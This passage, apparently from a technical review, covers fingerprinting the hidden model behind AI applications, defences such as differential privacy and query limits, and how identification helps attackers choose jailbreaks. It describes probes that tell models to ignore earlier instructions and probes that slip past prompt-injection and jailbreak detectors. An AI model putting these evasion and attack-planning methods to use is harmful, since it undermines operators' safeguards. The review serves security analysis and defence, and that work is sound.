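That is at least 30 responses for ε = 0.1 and 295 for ε = 0.01. The limit holds no matter how the attacker chooses probes, provided the guarantee still applies given everything earlier in the conversation.

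Reaching this minimum would take extraordinary luck, since every response would have to favour the same candidate as strongly as the guarantee permits, and in practice some favour the other. The largest average gain under the guarantee is ε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) nats per response, or roughly ε²/2 when ε is small. For ε = 0.1 this is 0.005 nats, so the attacker should expect to need about 590 responses, not 30. *Sample Complexity of Locally Differentially Private Quantum Hypothesis Testing* (2024) gives the general rule for telling two distributions apart when such a guarantee covers each observation: the number of observations needed is inversely proportional to ε² and to the square of the original separation between the distributions.

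Usually the operator cannot calculate how likely each response would be under every rival model, but can instead apply the guarantee to the alteration itself, so that changing the original response changes the probability of any given published response by at most a factor of e^ε. This is called local differential privacy, and it implies the guarantee above. *Local Differential Privacy Is Equivalent to Contraction of Eγ-Divergence* (2021) shows that in a long test, n protected observations are worth at most φn unprotected ones, where the fraction φ depends on the guarantee. *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions* (2026) reviews results of this kind, including one that limits φ to ((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))². With ε = 0.1, this cuts the attacker's evidence for A over B from 0.22 nats per response to at most 0.00055, so the attacker needs at least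 about 5,400 responses.

The protection is strong because the published response reveals very little about the original. When there are k possible responses, the simplest way to meet the guarantee is to publish the original with probability e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) and otherwise publish one of the others at random. With ε = 1, users get the original 73% of the time if there are two possible responses, but only 0.27% of the time if there are a thousand. An operator could do better by favouring replacements with a similar meaning, but free text has far more than a thousand possibilities, and many of them mean quite different things.

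Longer responses make the problem worse because the probability of a paragraph is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. If the words favour one candidate by only 0.1 nats each on average, a 200-word paragraph favours it by 20 nats. A single rare word can also break the guarantee. *Forty Questions* found that a model that outputs "petrichor" where most others output "lavender" tends to do so again. If another candidate never outputs that word, the likelihood ratio has no upper limit and no finite ε is large enough. The guarantee is therefore realistic for an application that returns yes or no, or one of a few labels, but rarely for one that writes paragraphs.

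### How much each query leaks

Instead of limiting the most revealing response, a defender can measure how much responses reveal on average. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, call the hidden property that an attacker wants to learn T, and everything the service shows in reply to one query Z. They argue that an attacker who accepts an error of δ needs at least

log₂(1/δ) / I(Z; T)

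queries, where I(Z; T) is the mutual information in bits. Halving the leak would double the number of queries, while a tenfold cut in the error would add only 3.3 bits to the information needed.

Kaneko and Baldwin did not test model identity, but the bound applies to it if T is the name of the model. The list of candidates has to be fairly long, however. Suppose there are two candidates, equally likely, and they always answer some probe differently. One query reveals one bit and settles the matter, yet the formula demands 4.3 queries for a 5% error. For K equally likely candidates, Kaneko and Baldwin also derive the bound

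((1 − δ) log₂ K − 1) / I(Z; T),

which does not have this problem. At a 5% error, it implies the simpler formula only when K is 49 or more.

For 42 candidates and a 5% error, the attacker needs at least 4.1 bits in total. LLMmap achieves roughly that error with eight queries, so the responses it uses must carry at least about half a bit each, on average. To guarantee that no attacker could do the same in under a thousand queries, a defender would have to reduce the leak to about 0.004 bits per response.

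The experiments covered seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. Kaneko and Baldwin tested three kinds of attack: recovering the hidden system prompt, obtaining a harmful response that the model should refuse to give, and recovering text that developers had made the model "unlearn". For each attack, they varied what the service displayed and counted the queries needed.

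Attacks took about a thousand queries when only the response text was visible. Showing token probabilities, which a model assigns to possible next words, reduced this to about a hundred, and showing the model's reasoning text reduced it to a few dozen. For attacks that adjusted each query to earlier responses, the number of queries was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated leak. On logarithmic scales the slopes ranged from −0.97 to −1.03, close to the −1 the theory predicts. Attacks that only paraphrased a fixed set of requests needed far more queries and did not follow this pattern.

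Token probabilities should be at least as helpful for identifying a model. In the three-candidate example, the attacker learns the class probabilities by watching many responses. If the service displayed those probabilities (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1), the attacker would identify A after a single query.

Kaneko and Baldwin also found that lower temperatures, which make a model's output less random, reduced the leak and made attacks slower. Lower temperatures could have the opposite effect on fingerprinting. If every model in the example always gave its most likely class, A would give class 1, B class 2 and C class 3, so one response would identify the model. An operator who turned down the temperature to protect the system prompt might therefore make the model easier to recognise.

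Kaneko and Baldwin trained a small language model to estimate the mutual information, using methods that give lower bounds. The true leak may therefore be larger than their estimate, in which case attackers need fewer queries than the defender expects. *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from their university, MBZUAI, adds that response times and caching can leak information that the text does not contain.

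### Fresh noise and fixed noise

In the three-candidate example, the operator draws the random replacements anew each time, so an attacker who repeats a probe can average out this fresh noise. The operator could instead fix the noise for each query, so that the same query always gets the same response. If that response is class 1, the attacker's belief in A rises to 0.47 after the first query and stays there however often the attacker repeats the query.

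Operators of databases that publish statistics about people have tried both kinds. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019) studied a system that adds fresh noise within fixed limits to its counts. When the noise was at most 2 in either direction, 100 queries were enough to remove it for most attributes. The operator can make the noise grow with the number of queries, but after many queries the answers are too inaccurate to use.

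Diffix, a commercial program that sits between analysts and a database, uses fixed noise, which its designers call "sticky". It generates the noise from the wording of the query and the set of people the query matches. *Diffix-Birch* (2018) explains the weakness of relying on wording. An analyst can add a condition that excludes no one, such as requiring everyone's age to be below 1,000, and the reworded query gets new noise. A defence based on wording has to recognise such rewordings.

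Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, showed that Diffix did not recognise enough logically equivalent queries. They used such queries to obtain new noise, and with at most 32 queries per person they inferred private attributes with 92% accuracy for 55% of the people in their datasets. The noise itself also leaked information because it depended on which people matched the query. The data-processing inequality gives no protection in that case, and it would not protect an operator whose noise depended on the model being hidden.

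Fixed noise is probably weaker still for language models, since an attacker can ask for the name of a bird in countless ways. The operator would have to recognise differently worded versions of a question and give them all the same response. Even that would not stop an attacker who asks a different question instead of repeating one. In *Forty Questions*, asking forty different questions once each identified the model 92.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for asking twenty questions twice each.

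### Limiting the number of queries

If each response leaks at most I bits, an attacker who can send N queries learns at most N × I bits, so the operator can limit N instead of reducing I. On its own this is impractical, because a limit low enough to stop an attack that needs eight queries would also stop ordinary conversations. A limit is more useful when added noise already forces the attacker to send more queries. In the example with half the responses replaced, the attacker needs an average of 56 responses, so a limit of 20 per account would usually stop an attacker who has only one account.

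Someone with three accounts could still identify the model by pooling the responses, because the attacker's evidence is a sum over responses, regardless of which account received each one. Pooling also defeats fixed noise if the operator draws the noise separately for each user.

Large-scale pooling already happens in distillation, which means training one model on another's responses. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account. In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describe operators who spread their requests across several providers and platforms so that no single one would notice.

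Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods have since reduced the data harvested in such attacks by 90 to 99%. But fingerprinting requires far fewer responses than distillation. A 99% reduction from 16 million exchanges would still leave 160,000, thousands of times more than an attacker needs to identify an unprotected model.

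### Whether a useful model can be hidden

A more precise version of Pasquini and colleagues' argument against fully hiding a useful model starts with an operator who chose model A over model B because A does better on some task. Users notice the difference only because A's responses to that task differ from B's, and an attacker can give the system the same task. If the operator altered A's responses until their probabilities matched B's on every query, A would do no better than B.

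If each response is scored between 0 and 1, the average scores of two models can differ by at most half their separation. Suppose that A answers 80% of a set of questions correctly and B answers 60%. As long as A keeps this advantage, their separation is at least 0.4, whatever else the operator does to the text. An attacker who can mark the answers would need about 32 questions on average to reach odds of 19 to 1 for A over B. The operator therefore cannot perfectly hide which model is running if one remains noticeably more useful than the other.

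The theory allows much more concealment when the models are almost equally good. If B answers 79% correctly instead of 60%, the attacker needs about 9,700 questions to reach the same odds from the scores alone. With reasoning turned off, the method in *Forty Questions* identified three providers' copies of Kimi K2.5 as the older Kimi K2, and it could not tell which of the two a fourth provider was running. Other probes might distinguish them, since this method only looks at one-word answers.

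The argument also doesn't apply to the habits that fingerprinting tools rely on. Few users care which bird a model names first, so an operator could change that answer with almost no loss of usefulness. A customer-service chatbot could refuse to name birds. The attacker would then have to ask about the company's products, where changing the responses is more likely to harm customers.

To hide the model perfectly, by making A's responses to a probe match B's exactly, the operator must change a share of all responses equal to at least half the separation, which is 30% in the three-candidate example. Replacing half the responses at random changes about a third of them, because some random draws match the original, and it only halves the separation. Targeted changes are therefore far more efficient than random noise. But to make them, the operator has to know how B would respond to every query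 an attacker might send, and for free text the easiest way to find out is to run B.

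## Experiments on identifying the model

The theory allows for anything from three queries to several thousand. In experiments, the number is near the bottom of that range, provided the attacker has prepared for configurations like the target's. Most of these experiments build on LLMmap, which Pasquini and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, or use it as a baseline.

### How LLMmap works

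Pasquini and colleagues tried several kinds of question, looking for ones that different models answer differently but that any one model answers consistently, whatever its configuration.

Questions about the model's own training, such as the size of its training set, help identify it because models often invent answers, which tend to differ between models. Requests for dangerous instructions work because developers train models to refuse them whatever the system prompt says, and different models word their refusals differently. Questions such as whether climate change is real draw on the same training but produce longer answers, which give the attacker more to compare. A greeting that mixes French and Spanish makes the model choose a language to reply in. Random strings distinguished the models poorly on their own, but weak probes can still help in combination, because some separate only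 a few particular models or work only in certain configurations.

Some of the probes also tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions. This weakens the influence of the system prompt, so the replies vary less between applications. Adding this instruction to the question of who created the model raised accuracy by 4%. It made little difference when added to requests that the model would refuse anyway.

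LLMmap starts with about 50 promising probes, some written by hand and some by GPT-4, and searches for a small set that works well together. There are about 537 million ways to choose eight probes from 50, and testing each set would mean training a classifier on it. LLMmap therefore uses a greedy search, which picks the best single probe and then repeatedly adds the probe that most improves the set. Choosing eight probes this way takes only 372 training runs. A greedy search never reconsiders an earlier choice, so it can miss the best set, and LLMmap does not claim to have found it.

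To interpret the replies, LLMmap passes each query and each response through an embedding model, which turns text into a list of 1,024 numbers that reflects its meaning. A small transformer, the type of neural network that language models also use, then processes all eight query-response pairs together and scores each of the 42 candidate models. This classifier has about 8 million parameters, so it runs on an ordinary computer. Including the queries helps it handle probes that the attacker has reworded.

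The training data came from 75 simulated applications for each model. Each application had a randomly chosen temperature, repetition setting and system prompt, and about a fifth also used document retrieval or instructions to reason step by step. The team wrote or collected 60 system prompts and kept half for testing, and it split the retrieval and reasoning templates the same way. The classifier never saw the test prompts during training, so it could not score well just by learning how each model behaves under 30 particular system prompts.

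### Accuracy on 42 models

LLMmap identified the right model about 90% of the time after three queries and 95.3% of the time after eight. Further queries improved accuracy little. Identifying one of 42 equally likely models takes 5.4 bits of information, and by Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information, an attacker who is right 90% of the time must have at least 4.4 bits. The first three responses therefore supply about 1.5 bits each on average, and the next five can add at most one bit in total.

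Pasquini and colleagues ran the same greedy search on 30 random everyday instructions and on 30 questions that GPT-4o had written for the purpose. Both sets were less accurate than LLMmap's own probes. GPT-4o's questions did better than the everyday instructions and included several of the same ideas as LLMmap's probes.

The classifier's scores are an approximate posterior that assumes a prior of 1 in 42 for each model, because the training data contain the same number of applications for every model. An attacker with other information about which models are likely can multiply each score by that model's prior probability and rescale. For example, if the classifier gives model A 0.3 and model B 0.5, but A is four times as likely as B based on public reports, the odds become 2.4 to 1 in favour of A.

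The classifier also partly handles unknown system prompts. It takes all eight responses from an application as one input, so it can learn which responses tend to occur together under the same prompt. The accuracy figures measure only how often it ranks the correct model first, so a score of 0.9 may not mean a 90% chance of being right.

Unlike the Bayesian attacker, LLMmap fixes its probes in advance. If the first three replies leave only two plausible candidates, it still sends the remaining five questions, even if both candidates would answer them alike.

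### Identification from everyday prompts

Unusual probes are easy for an operator to notice, so Pasquini and colleagues also tested ordinary ones. They drew three random sets of 30 prompts from Stanford Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 instructions for training language models. The prompts asked for things like a film recommendation, the area of a triangle or a short biography. They retrained the classifier on each set, and it reached about 90% accuracy within 30 queries.

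The specialised probes reach that level with three queries, so an attacker using everyday prompts needs roughly ten times as many. Everyday prompts also require more training data. With 75 applications for each of 42 models, a set of 30 prompts requires 94,500 training responses, compared with 25,200 for a set of eight. But the attacker can draw a fresh set for each target, and the operator has no obvious way to tell these queries from a customer's.

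### Relatives, descendants and unknown models

LLMmap's closed-set classifier correctly identified 41 of the 42 models at least 90% of the time. Its accuracy was about 85% for the other model, Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it often mistook for Smaug-Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Abacus.AI's fine-tuned version of that model.

Fine-tuning seems to change a model's fingerprint more when it changes more of the model's behaviour. Pasquini and colleagues compared five fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the original. The closest was a version modified to stop refusing harmful requests, since it still answered most other questions as before. The most distant was a version trained on medical data, which described itself as an OpenAI model and worded its refusals differently.

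*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether one model derives from another. The method makes small edits to a query and checks whether they change both models' responses in similar ways. It needs no training and did better than earlier training-free methods on LeaFBench, a set of tests for this task.

To identify models outside the training set, an attacker needs LLMmap's open-set version, which matches the target against a database of stored fingerprints. It correctly identified models it had trained on 91% of the time. The team also left out each of the 42 models in turn, retrained on the other 41, and added the missing model's fingerprint to the database without training on that model. Average accuracy on the missing models was 81%. It was about 82% on ten other models that had not been used to design the probes. Training on earlier models from the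 same family did not help, because the database then contained more similar models that could be confused with the target.

Recognising that a model is missing from the database is harder. A limit on the distance to the nearest fingerprint was unreliable because typical distances vary from model to model. LLMmap therefore uses a second classifier, based on the distribution of distances to all the stored fingerprints. It was right 82% of the time on the ten other models, in a test where guessing would score about 50%.

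### Choosing three probes

*Attacks & Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (Kurian, Holland and Oesch, 2025) replaced the greedy search with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The program builds a set of probes from a pool of 50, one at a time. It receives a reward only after completing the set and training LLMmap's classifier on the responses. The reward rises with the classifier's accuracy and falls with the number of probes. Because the reward covers the whole set, the program can in principle find probes that work well only in combination, which a greedy search may miss.

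The program selected three probes. In 20 attempts on each of nine models, these identified the model correctly 169 times out of 180 (93.9%), compared with 148 times (82.2%) for three probes chosen at random. SmolLM2 accounted for more than a third of the difference, as the program's probes identified it 13 times and the random ones five times.

The result shows that the choice of questions matters, but Kurian and colleagues compared reinforcement learning only with random selection, so it does not show that reinforcement learning selects better than a greedy search. The program took about 7,000 attempts to settle on its answer, though there are only 19,600 possible sets of three questions. The task was also easier than LLMmap's, because the nine models were small and the applications differed only in their sampling settings, not in their system prompts. LLMmap's first three probes reached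 about 90% accuracy on 42 models with varied prompts. The program learned from many responses while building the set, but the finished set is fixed, like LLMmap's, so an attacker sends the same three questions whatever the target replies.

### Probes that depend on earlier responses

*AdaptPrint* describes a tool whose probes do change with the target's replies. It begins with a question suited to the application, such as a shopping question for a shopping assistant. Another language model writes this question, under instructions to make it specific enough that one model will answer it in much the same way each time, but not so simple that every model gives the same answer. The tool then compares the target with the candidates in three stages:

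- **Direct probing.** Each candidate answers the same question, and the tool compares its answer with the target's.
- **Continuation probing.** The tool cuts the target's answer at three points and asks each candidate to continue from there. It compares each continuation with what the target actually wrote.
- **Follow-up probing.** The helper model reads the target's answer and writes a further question about it. The target and the candidates all answer this question with the earlier exchange in view.

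The continuation stage tries to reduce the effect of the hidden system prompt. It gives the candidates half of the target's answer, which is usually much longer than the original question and already reflects the system prompt, so it supplies some of the context they lack. In a preliminary test with four open-weight models, the team measured the probability each model assigned to every response, and each model generally assigned the highest probability to its own responses. That probability is the likelihood in Bayes' rule, but most proprietary services do not calculate it for user-supplied text. AdaptPrint therefore has the candidates generate text and scores how similar it is to the target's in meaning and wording.

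The team tested 12 target models under 18 system prompts, with 27 candidates. Each initial question requires two queries to the target, one for the question and one for the follow-up. With one initial question, the tool's first choice was right between 56% and 66% of the time, depending on the question. Accuracy rose to 75.5% with two initial questions and 80.6% with three. With three, the right model was among its top five choices 92% of the time.

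The continuation stage sends nothing to the target, because it reuses an answer the attacker already has. With three initial questions, direct probing alone identified the model correctly 61.6% of the time, and adding continuations raised this to 73.6%. Adding the follow-ups raised it to 80.6% but doubled the number of queries. An attacker who worries about detection can therefore improve accuracy considerably by doing more work on the candidates instead of asking the target more questions.

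On the same 27 candidates, LLMmap was right only 36.6% of the time. ZeroPrint, which measures how small changes to a code-completion question alter the answer, reached 48.1%. These figures come from AdaptPrint's own developers, and their set-up put both rival tools at a disadvantage because the tools' stored fingerprints came from a single general-purpose system prompt. When the developers supplied fingerprints from the other system prompts and reduced the list to 12 candidates, LLMmap rose to 57.4% and ZeroPrint to 78.2%, against 87.0% for AdaptPrint. Most of AdaptPrint's original lead over ZeroPrint therefore disappears when an attacker prepares for varied system prompts.

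AdaptPrint has a clearer advantage in avoiding filters. A common prompt-injection detector flagged three of LLMmap's eight probes, and a jailbreak detector flagged four. Neither flagged any of AdaptPrint's 48 initial questions. A filter for off-topic queries rejected 133 of 144 LLMmap probes but only three of 54 AdaptPrint questions.

AdaptPrint often failed to recognise Xiaomi's mimo-v2.5, which writes much longer answers than the other models, because extra text lowers its similarity score, a measure of shared wording. With a different measure, it identified the model in 13 of 18 cases, but using that measure for every model cut overall accuracy to 32.4%. A classifier that learns from examples, like LLMmap's, could learn that long answers are typical of mimo-v2.5.

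AdaptPrint can also return no match if the two best candidates score almost equally. Requiring a larger gap between their scores rejects more unknown models but also more correct identifications.

Das and Gupta's attacker would use the replies to pick the probe that best separates the remaining candidate models, whereas AdaptPrint's follow-up question just continues the conversation. The experiment therefore shows that using the target's own text helps, but it does not measure how many queries an attacker could save by choosing each probe for its expected information gain.

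### Ordinary conversation

An attacker may be able to identify a model from ordinary conversation, without special questions. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, had a small language model hold 240,000 conversations with chatbots on 70 topics, mostly customer service and negotiation. The chatbots ran on six models, each under 40 system prompts. A simple classifier that counted words, short character sequences and features such as punctuation identified the model from a few turns 98% of the time. It distinguished gpt-oss-20b from gpt-oss-120b, two sizes of the same OpenAI model, with 95% accuracy.

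The classifier chose among only six models, compared with LLMmap's 42, and it had about a thousand labelled conversations for each combination of model and system prompt. White and colleagues do not report using different system prompts for training and testing in this task. Every model ran under every system prompt, so the prompts alone could not have revealed the model. But the classifier may have learned how each model behaves under those particular prompts, so it could be less accurate on a new application.

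System prompts also affect responses in ways that can be detected. In a second task, the team tested whether their method could tell if two conversations came from the same chatbot when both used the same model and only the system prompt might differ. It gave a matching pair a higher score than a non-matching pair 77% of the time, and 94% of the time when it had 50 conversations from each chatbot. It had not seen any of these system prompts in training. Matching needs no list of candidates, so an investigator could use it to link two scam accounts, or a customer could use it to notice that a service has changed, without knowing the models involved. The method also worked on real airline chatbots, scoring 87% for a single comparison even after the team removed names, destinations and the opening message. The airlines do not disclose their models, so the team could not use these conversations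 to test whether the classifier names the right one.

The attacker still controlled the conversations that White and colleagues used. A passive observer has to work with whatever other people ask. For this case, Bhardwaj and Mishra trained a classifier on 14 models' answers to 5,000 prompts from real users. They tested it on answers from 1,000 simulated applications with new system prompts, and compared it with their own reconstruction of LLMmap and with a combination of the two.

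| Number of outputs | LLMmap | Passive classifier | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.8% | 70.8% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 73.4% | 73.2% | 83.2% |
| 5 | 73.3% | 78.8% | 85.6% |
| 8 | 74.8% | 79.5% | 85.7% |
| 10 | 74.4% | 79.4% | 86.5% |

The passive classifier did about as well as LLMmap with one or two outputs and better with five or more. Combining the two methods was more accurate with five outputs than either method alone was with ten, so the advantage does not come only from having more text. The special probes and the ordinary answers must therefore carry partly different information about a model. When Bhardwaj and Mishra broke the results down by model family, the combination was right at least 92% of the time for each of eight families, which suggests that many of the remaining errors confused closely related models.

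The combination takes a weighted average of the two classifiers' probabilities, whereas Bayes' rule would multiply them if the two kinds of evidence were independent. Suppose there are two equally likely candidates and both classifiers give the first a probability of 0.8. The average is 0.8, but multiplying gives odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. Averaging therefore understates the combined evidence when the classifiers agree, but it is safer when one of them is confidently wrong, which can happen if an unfamiliar system prompt has changed the model's style.

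### Timing and encrypted traffic

Many services send a response piece by piece as the model generates it. Encryption hides the words, but anyone who can see the network traffic can still record when each piece arrives and how large it is. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested whether these timings and sizes reveal the model to an observer on the network path, such as an internet provider. They ran ten open-weight models on their own server, sent each model 60 prompts, repeating each prompt 100 times, and tested their classifier on prompts that were not in its training data.

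Timing alone identified which of the ten models produced a response 66.5% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The typical gap between pieces of a response ranged from about 19 to 52 milliseconds across the models, but the ranges for individual models overlapped. Packet sizes alone identified the model 87.8% of the time. Features that described bursts of packets, including their size, duration and spacing, reached 94.2%, and all the features together reached 95.7%. Removing the timing features made no difference, because the burst features already contained most of the same information. These figures come from a test with one response per model and prompt. The highest reported accuracy for identifying the ten models is 97.7%.

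The sizes depend on the text. Models differ in how they divide words into tokens and how they format and end their answers, and the server sent each piece of text as a separate message. This is probably why the classifier could distinguish Qwen3-14B-Base from a version of it with further training on scientific reasoning. A service that sent each response all at once would hide most of these details.

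Timing would probably be a weaker clue outside the laboratory. All ten models ran on the same hardware, so differences in speed came mainly from the models. The same model may run faster or slower at another provider or at a busy time of day. Pouryousef and colleagues describe the result as a fingerprint of the whole serving system. Wrapping the prompts in additional instructions lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%, and changing the temperature lowered it to between 75% and 89%. An ordinary user of the application can also measure response times and could combine them with the text, but none of these experiments tests how much that would help.

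### Comparing the experiments

| Study | Candidates | Some of the newest models | Evidence | Best accuracy | Can reject unknown models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | 42 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 fixed probes | 95.3% | In the open-set version |
| Kurian and colleagues | 9 | SmolLM2, Qwen2-1.5B | 3 fixed probes | 93.9% | No |
| Bhardwaj and Mishra | 14 | DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 | Probes and ordinary answers | 86.5% | No |
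| *AdaptPrint* | 27 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 6 queries, half of them follow-ups | 80.6% | Yes |
| White and colleagues | 6 | gpt-oss-120b, GPT-4.1-nano | A few turns of conversation | 98% | No, but can match two conversations |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | 10 | Qwen3-14B, Phi-4-Mini | Encrypted traffic from one response | 97.7% | No |

The figures in the accuracy column can't be used to rank the methods, because the tasks differ too much. Identification is harder when there are more candidate models. In Pouryousef and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 92% when the number of candidates rose from five to 20. Identification is harder still when the candidates include closely related models.

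LLMmap's results suggest that the applications' configurations affect accuracy even more than the number of candidate models. LLMmap was right 95% of the time among 42 models in its developers' test, about 74% among 14 models in Bhardwaj and Mishra's, and 37% among 27 models in AdaptPrint's. LLMmap's developers used different system prompts for training and testing but took them from the same collection. Bhardwaj and Mishra wrote new prompts for the test, and they trained LLMmap at low temperatures and tested it at high ones. AdaptPrint's developers used much longer system prompts from public collections and gave LLMmap reference fingerprints from only one prompt. An attacker who knows roughly what kind of application the target is can prepare for it and should do better than 37%. The 95% figure is realistic only if the target's configuration resembles those the attacker trained on.

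The candidate lists are also old or consist mainly of small models. LLMmap and the study by Bhardwaj and Mishra both report how accuracy rises with the number of queries, but neither includes a Claude model newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AdaptPrint reports accuracy for two, four and six queries on more recent models, but most of them are inexpensive, and the list includes no Claude models and no OpenAI models from the GPT-5 series or later. The closest figures for leading models come from CAPTA's multiple-choice questions, where the number of answers needed varied widely between models. An average over all candidates would hide that variation, which matters to an operator deciding how many queries to allow.

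## How much identification helps an attack

Once an attacker has questioned a system, they have a belief b(i) in each candidate model i and must choose an attack. If s(a, i) is the probability that attack a succeeds when model i is running, the expected success of attack a is

Σᵢ b(i) s(a, i),

and the attacker does best by choosing the attack with the largest sum. Probing improves the beliefs, but how much that helps depends on the success rates, and so on how well attacks transfer between models.

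### Expected success in the three-candidate example

Suppose the attacker has prepared one attack for each of models A, B and C. Each succeeds 80% of the time on its own model (a matched attack) and 20% of the time on the other two (a mismatched attack). The attacker's best choice is the attack matched to the most likely model. Its expected success rate is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the probability the attacker assigns to that model.

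| Response | Expected success | With half the responses replaced at random | Average over all possible runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Class 1 | 56% | 48% | 52% |
| Class 1 | 67% | 56% | 56% |
| Class 2 | 64% | 54% | 58% |
| Class 1 | 71% | 61% | 60% |

The second column follows the same four responses as before, and the third assumes the attacker has allowed for the noise. The last column averages over every possible series of unaltered responses, with the three models equally likely. It ends at 60% instead of 71% because most runs favour one model less clearly than these four responses do. On average, the first question adds 12 percentage points and the next three together add only 8.

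The 0.6 in the formula is the gap between matched and mismatched success rates, and it determines how much identification can add. If mismatched attacks succeeded 70% of the time instead of 20%, using the same four responses to identify the model would raise expected success only from 73% to 79%.

Identification also matters less if the attacker can try more than once. If the outcomes are independent, an attacker who asks no questions and tries all three attacks in turn succeeds 87% of the time, compared with 80% for one who knows the model but attacks only once. Identification is therefore most useful when a failed attack would alert the operator or use up the only opportunity.

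### Whether to probe again or attack

Each probe also takes time or money, or risks detection. Suppose each question carries a 10% chance that the operator notices and blocks the attacker. Asking one question and then attacking succeeds 0.9 × 52% = 47% of the time, compared with 40% for attacking immediately, so the first question is worth asking.

The attacker's best next step depends on the response. If it is class 1, attacking now succeeds 56% of the time. Asking one more question first would raise the average to 58%, but the risk of detection reduces that to 52%, so attacking now is better. If the response is class 2, attacking now succeeds 44% of the time and asking again gives 46% even with the risk, so asking again is better. If the risk of detection were above 23% per question, the attacker would do best to attack without asking any.

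A question is useful to an attacker only if some response to it would change the choice of attack. In the example, after two class 1 responses, the attacker would choose the attack on A whatever the third response was. A third question would therefore leave the average success at 67%, even though it would reduce uncertainty about the model. So the information-gain rule, which suits an investigator who wants to name the model, can lead an attacker to ask too many questions. An attacker may do best to stop well short of 95% certainty.

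A failed attack also gives evidence about which model is running. Suppose the attacker tries the attack matched to A after the four responses, and it fails. Failure has a probability of 0.2 if A is running and 0.8 otherwise, so the attacker's belief in A falls from 0.85 to 0.59. Another attack matched to A would still be the best choice, but if that also failed, B would become the most likely model, at 0.71. The calculation assumes that the two failures are independent and that the model, not the surrounding software, caused them. If a filter blocked half of all attacks regardless of the model, one failure would divide the odds of A over B by 1.5 instead of 4.

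*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) shows how well a model can be identified from how often different jailbreaks work on it. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse. The team gave each of 75 small language models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, and recorded how often each of the resulting 150 models complied with thousands of jailbreak prompts. The compliance rates on 50 random prompts were enough to match a model to its twin, among all 75 possibilities, 98% of the time. But this took a thousand responses per model, because the team sent each prompt 20 times. An attacker who sent a thousand jailbreaks to a commercial service would be much easier to notice than one who asked eight odd questions.

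### Attacking several candidates at once

An attacker who is unsure of the model does not have to bet on one candidate. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, describe an attacker with partial knowledge, called a grey-box attacker, who weights each candidate by belief and attacks the mixture. If p(y | x, i) is the probability that model i gives output y for input x, the mixture is

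p(y | x) = Σᵢ b(i) p(y | x, i).

The attacker searches for a small change to x that moves this mixture towards the desired output. At each step, the program picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and uses it to estimate which change would help. As the real system returns outputs, the attacker can update the weights by Bayes' rule, which concentrates the search on the candidates that remain plausible.

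Arce and colleagues proposed this updating but did not test it. The attacker also has to choose a suitable goal for the mixture. If the attacker wants a numerical prediction of 3, and two equally likely candidates predict 1 and 5, the mixture's average is 3 but the attack fails on both candidates. Maximising the probability of success avoids this problem, because the mixture's success rate is then the expected success in the formula above.

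The team tested how well attacks work when the attacker builds them on the wrong model. In one experiment, the attacker altered a wine's reported measurements to raise its predicted market value. Not knowing the design of the target's small neural network made almost no difference. Having only a third of the training data made the attack less accurate, and having only the seven least informative of the eleven measurements made it even less accurate. In another experiment, with a simple regression model, the attacker's data and prior assumptions differed from the target's, and attempts to make the target less certain of its predictions failed at every strength tested. The effect of a mismatch can therefore depend on the attacker's goal as well as on the models.

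An older study, *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017), tested identification followed by attack on 19 image classifiers from five families of network design. From a classifier's responses to 100 ordinary images, the researchers' program named the right family 90.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers then made nearly invisible changes to images so that the target classifier would mislabel them.

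| What the attacker knew | Images mislabelled |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so the attack covered several families | 82.2% |
| The family that the program predicted | 85.7% |
| The true family | 86.2% |
| The exact model, with its weights | 100% |

The classifiers mislabelled about 31% of these images even without an attack. Predicting the family added only 3.5 points because the uninformed attacker could already do well by building one attack against a network from every family. An attack built on a single wrong family did much worse. For example, attacks built on SqueezeNet networks made ResNet networks mislabel 39% of images, compared with 87% for attacks built on other ResNets. Knowing the exact model added another 14 points, so the version mattered more than the family for this kind of attack.

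Oh and colleagues also noted a conflict between learning about a network quickly and avoiding detection. In a separate experiment on classifiers of handwritten digits, artificial images designed to reveal a network's internal details worked better than ordinary ones but were easier to spot.

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied Gmail's malware detection in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. Gmail routes attachments to specialised malware scanners by file type, and one of the programs that determine the type is Magika, a small neural network that Google had released publicly. An attacker can change a few bytes of a file to make Magika misjudge its type, which sends the file to the wrong scanner.

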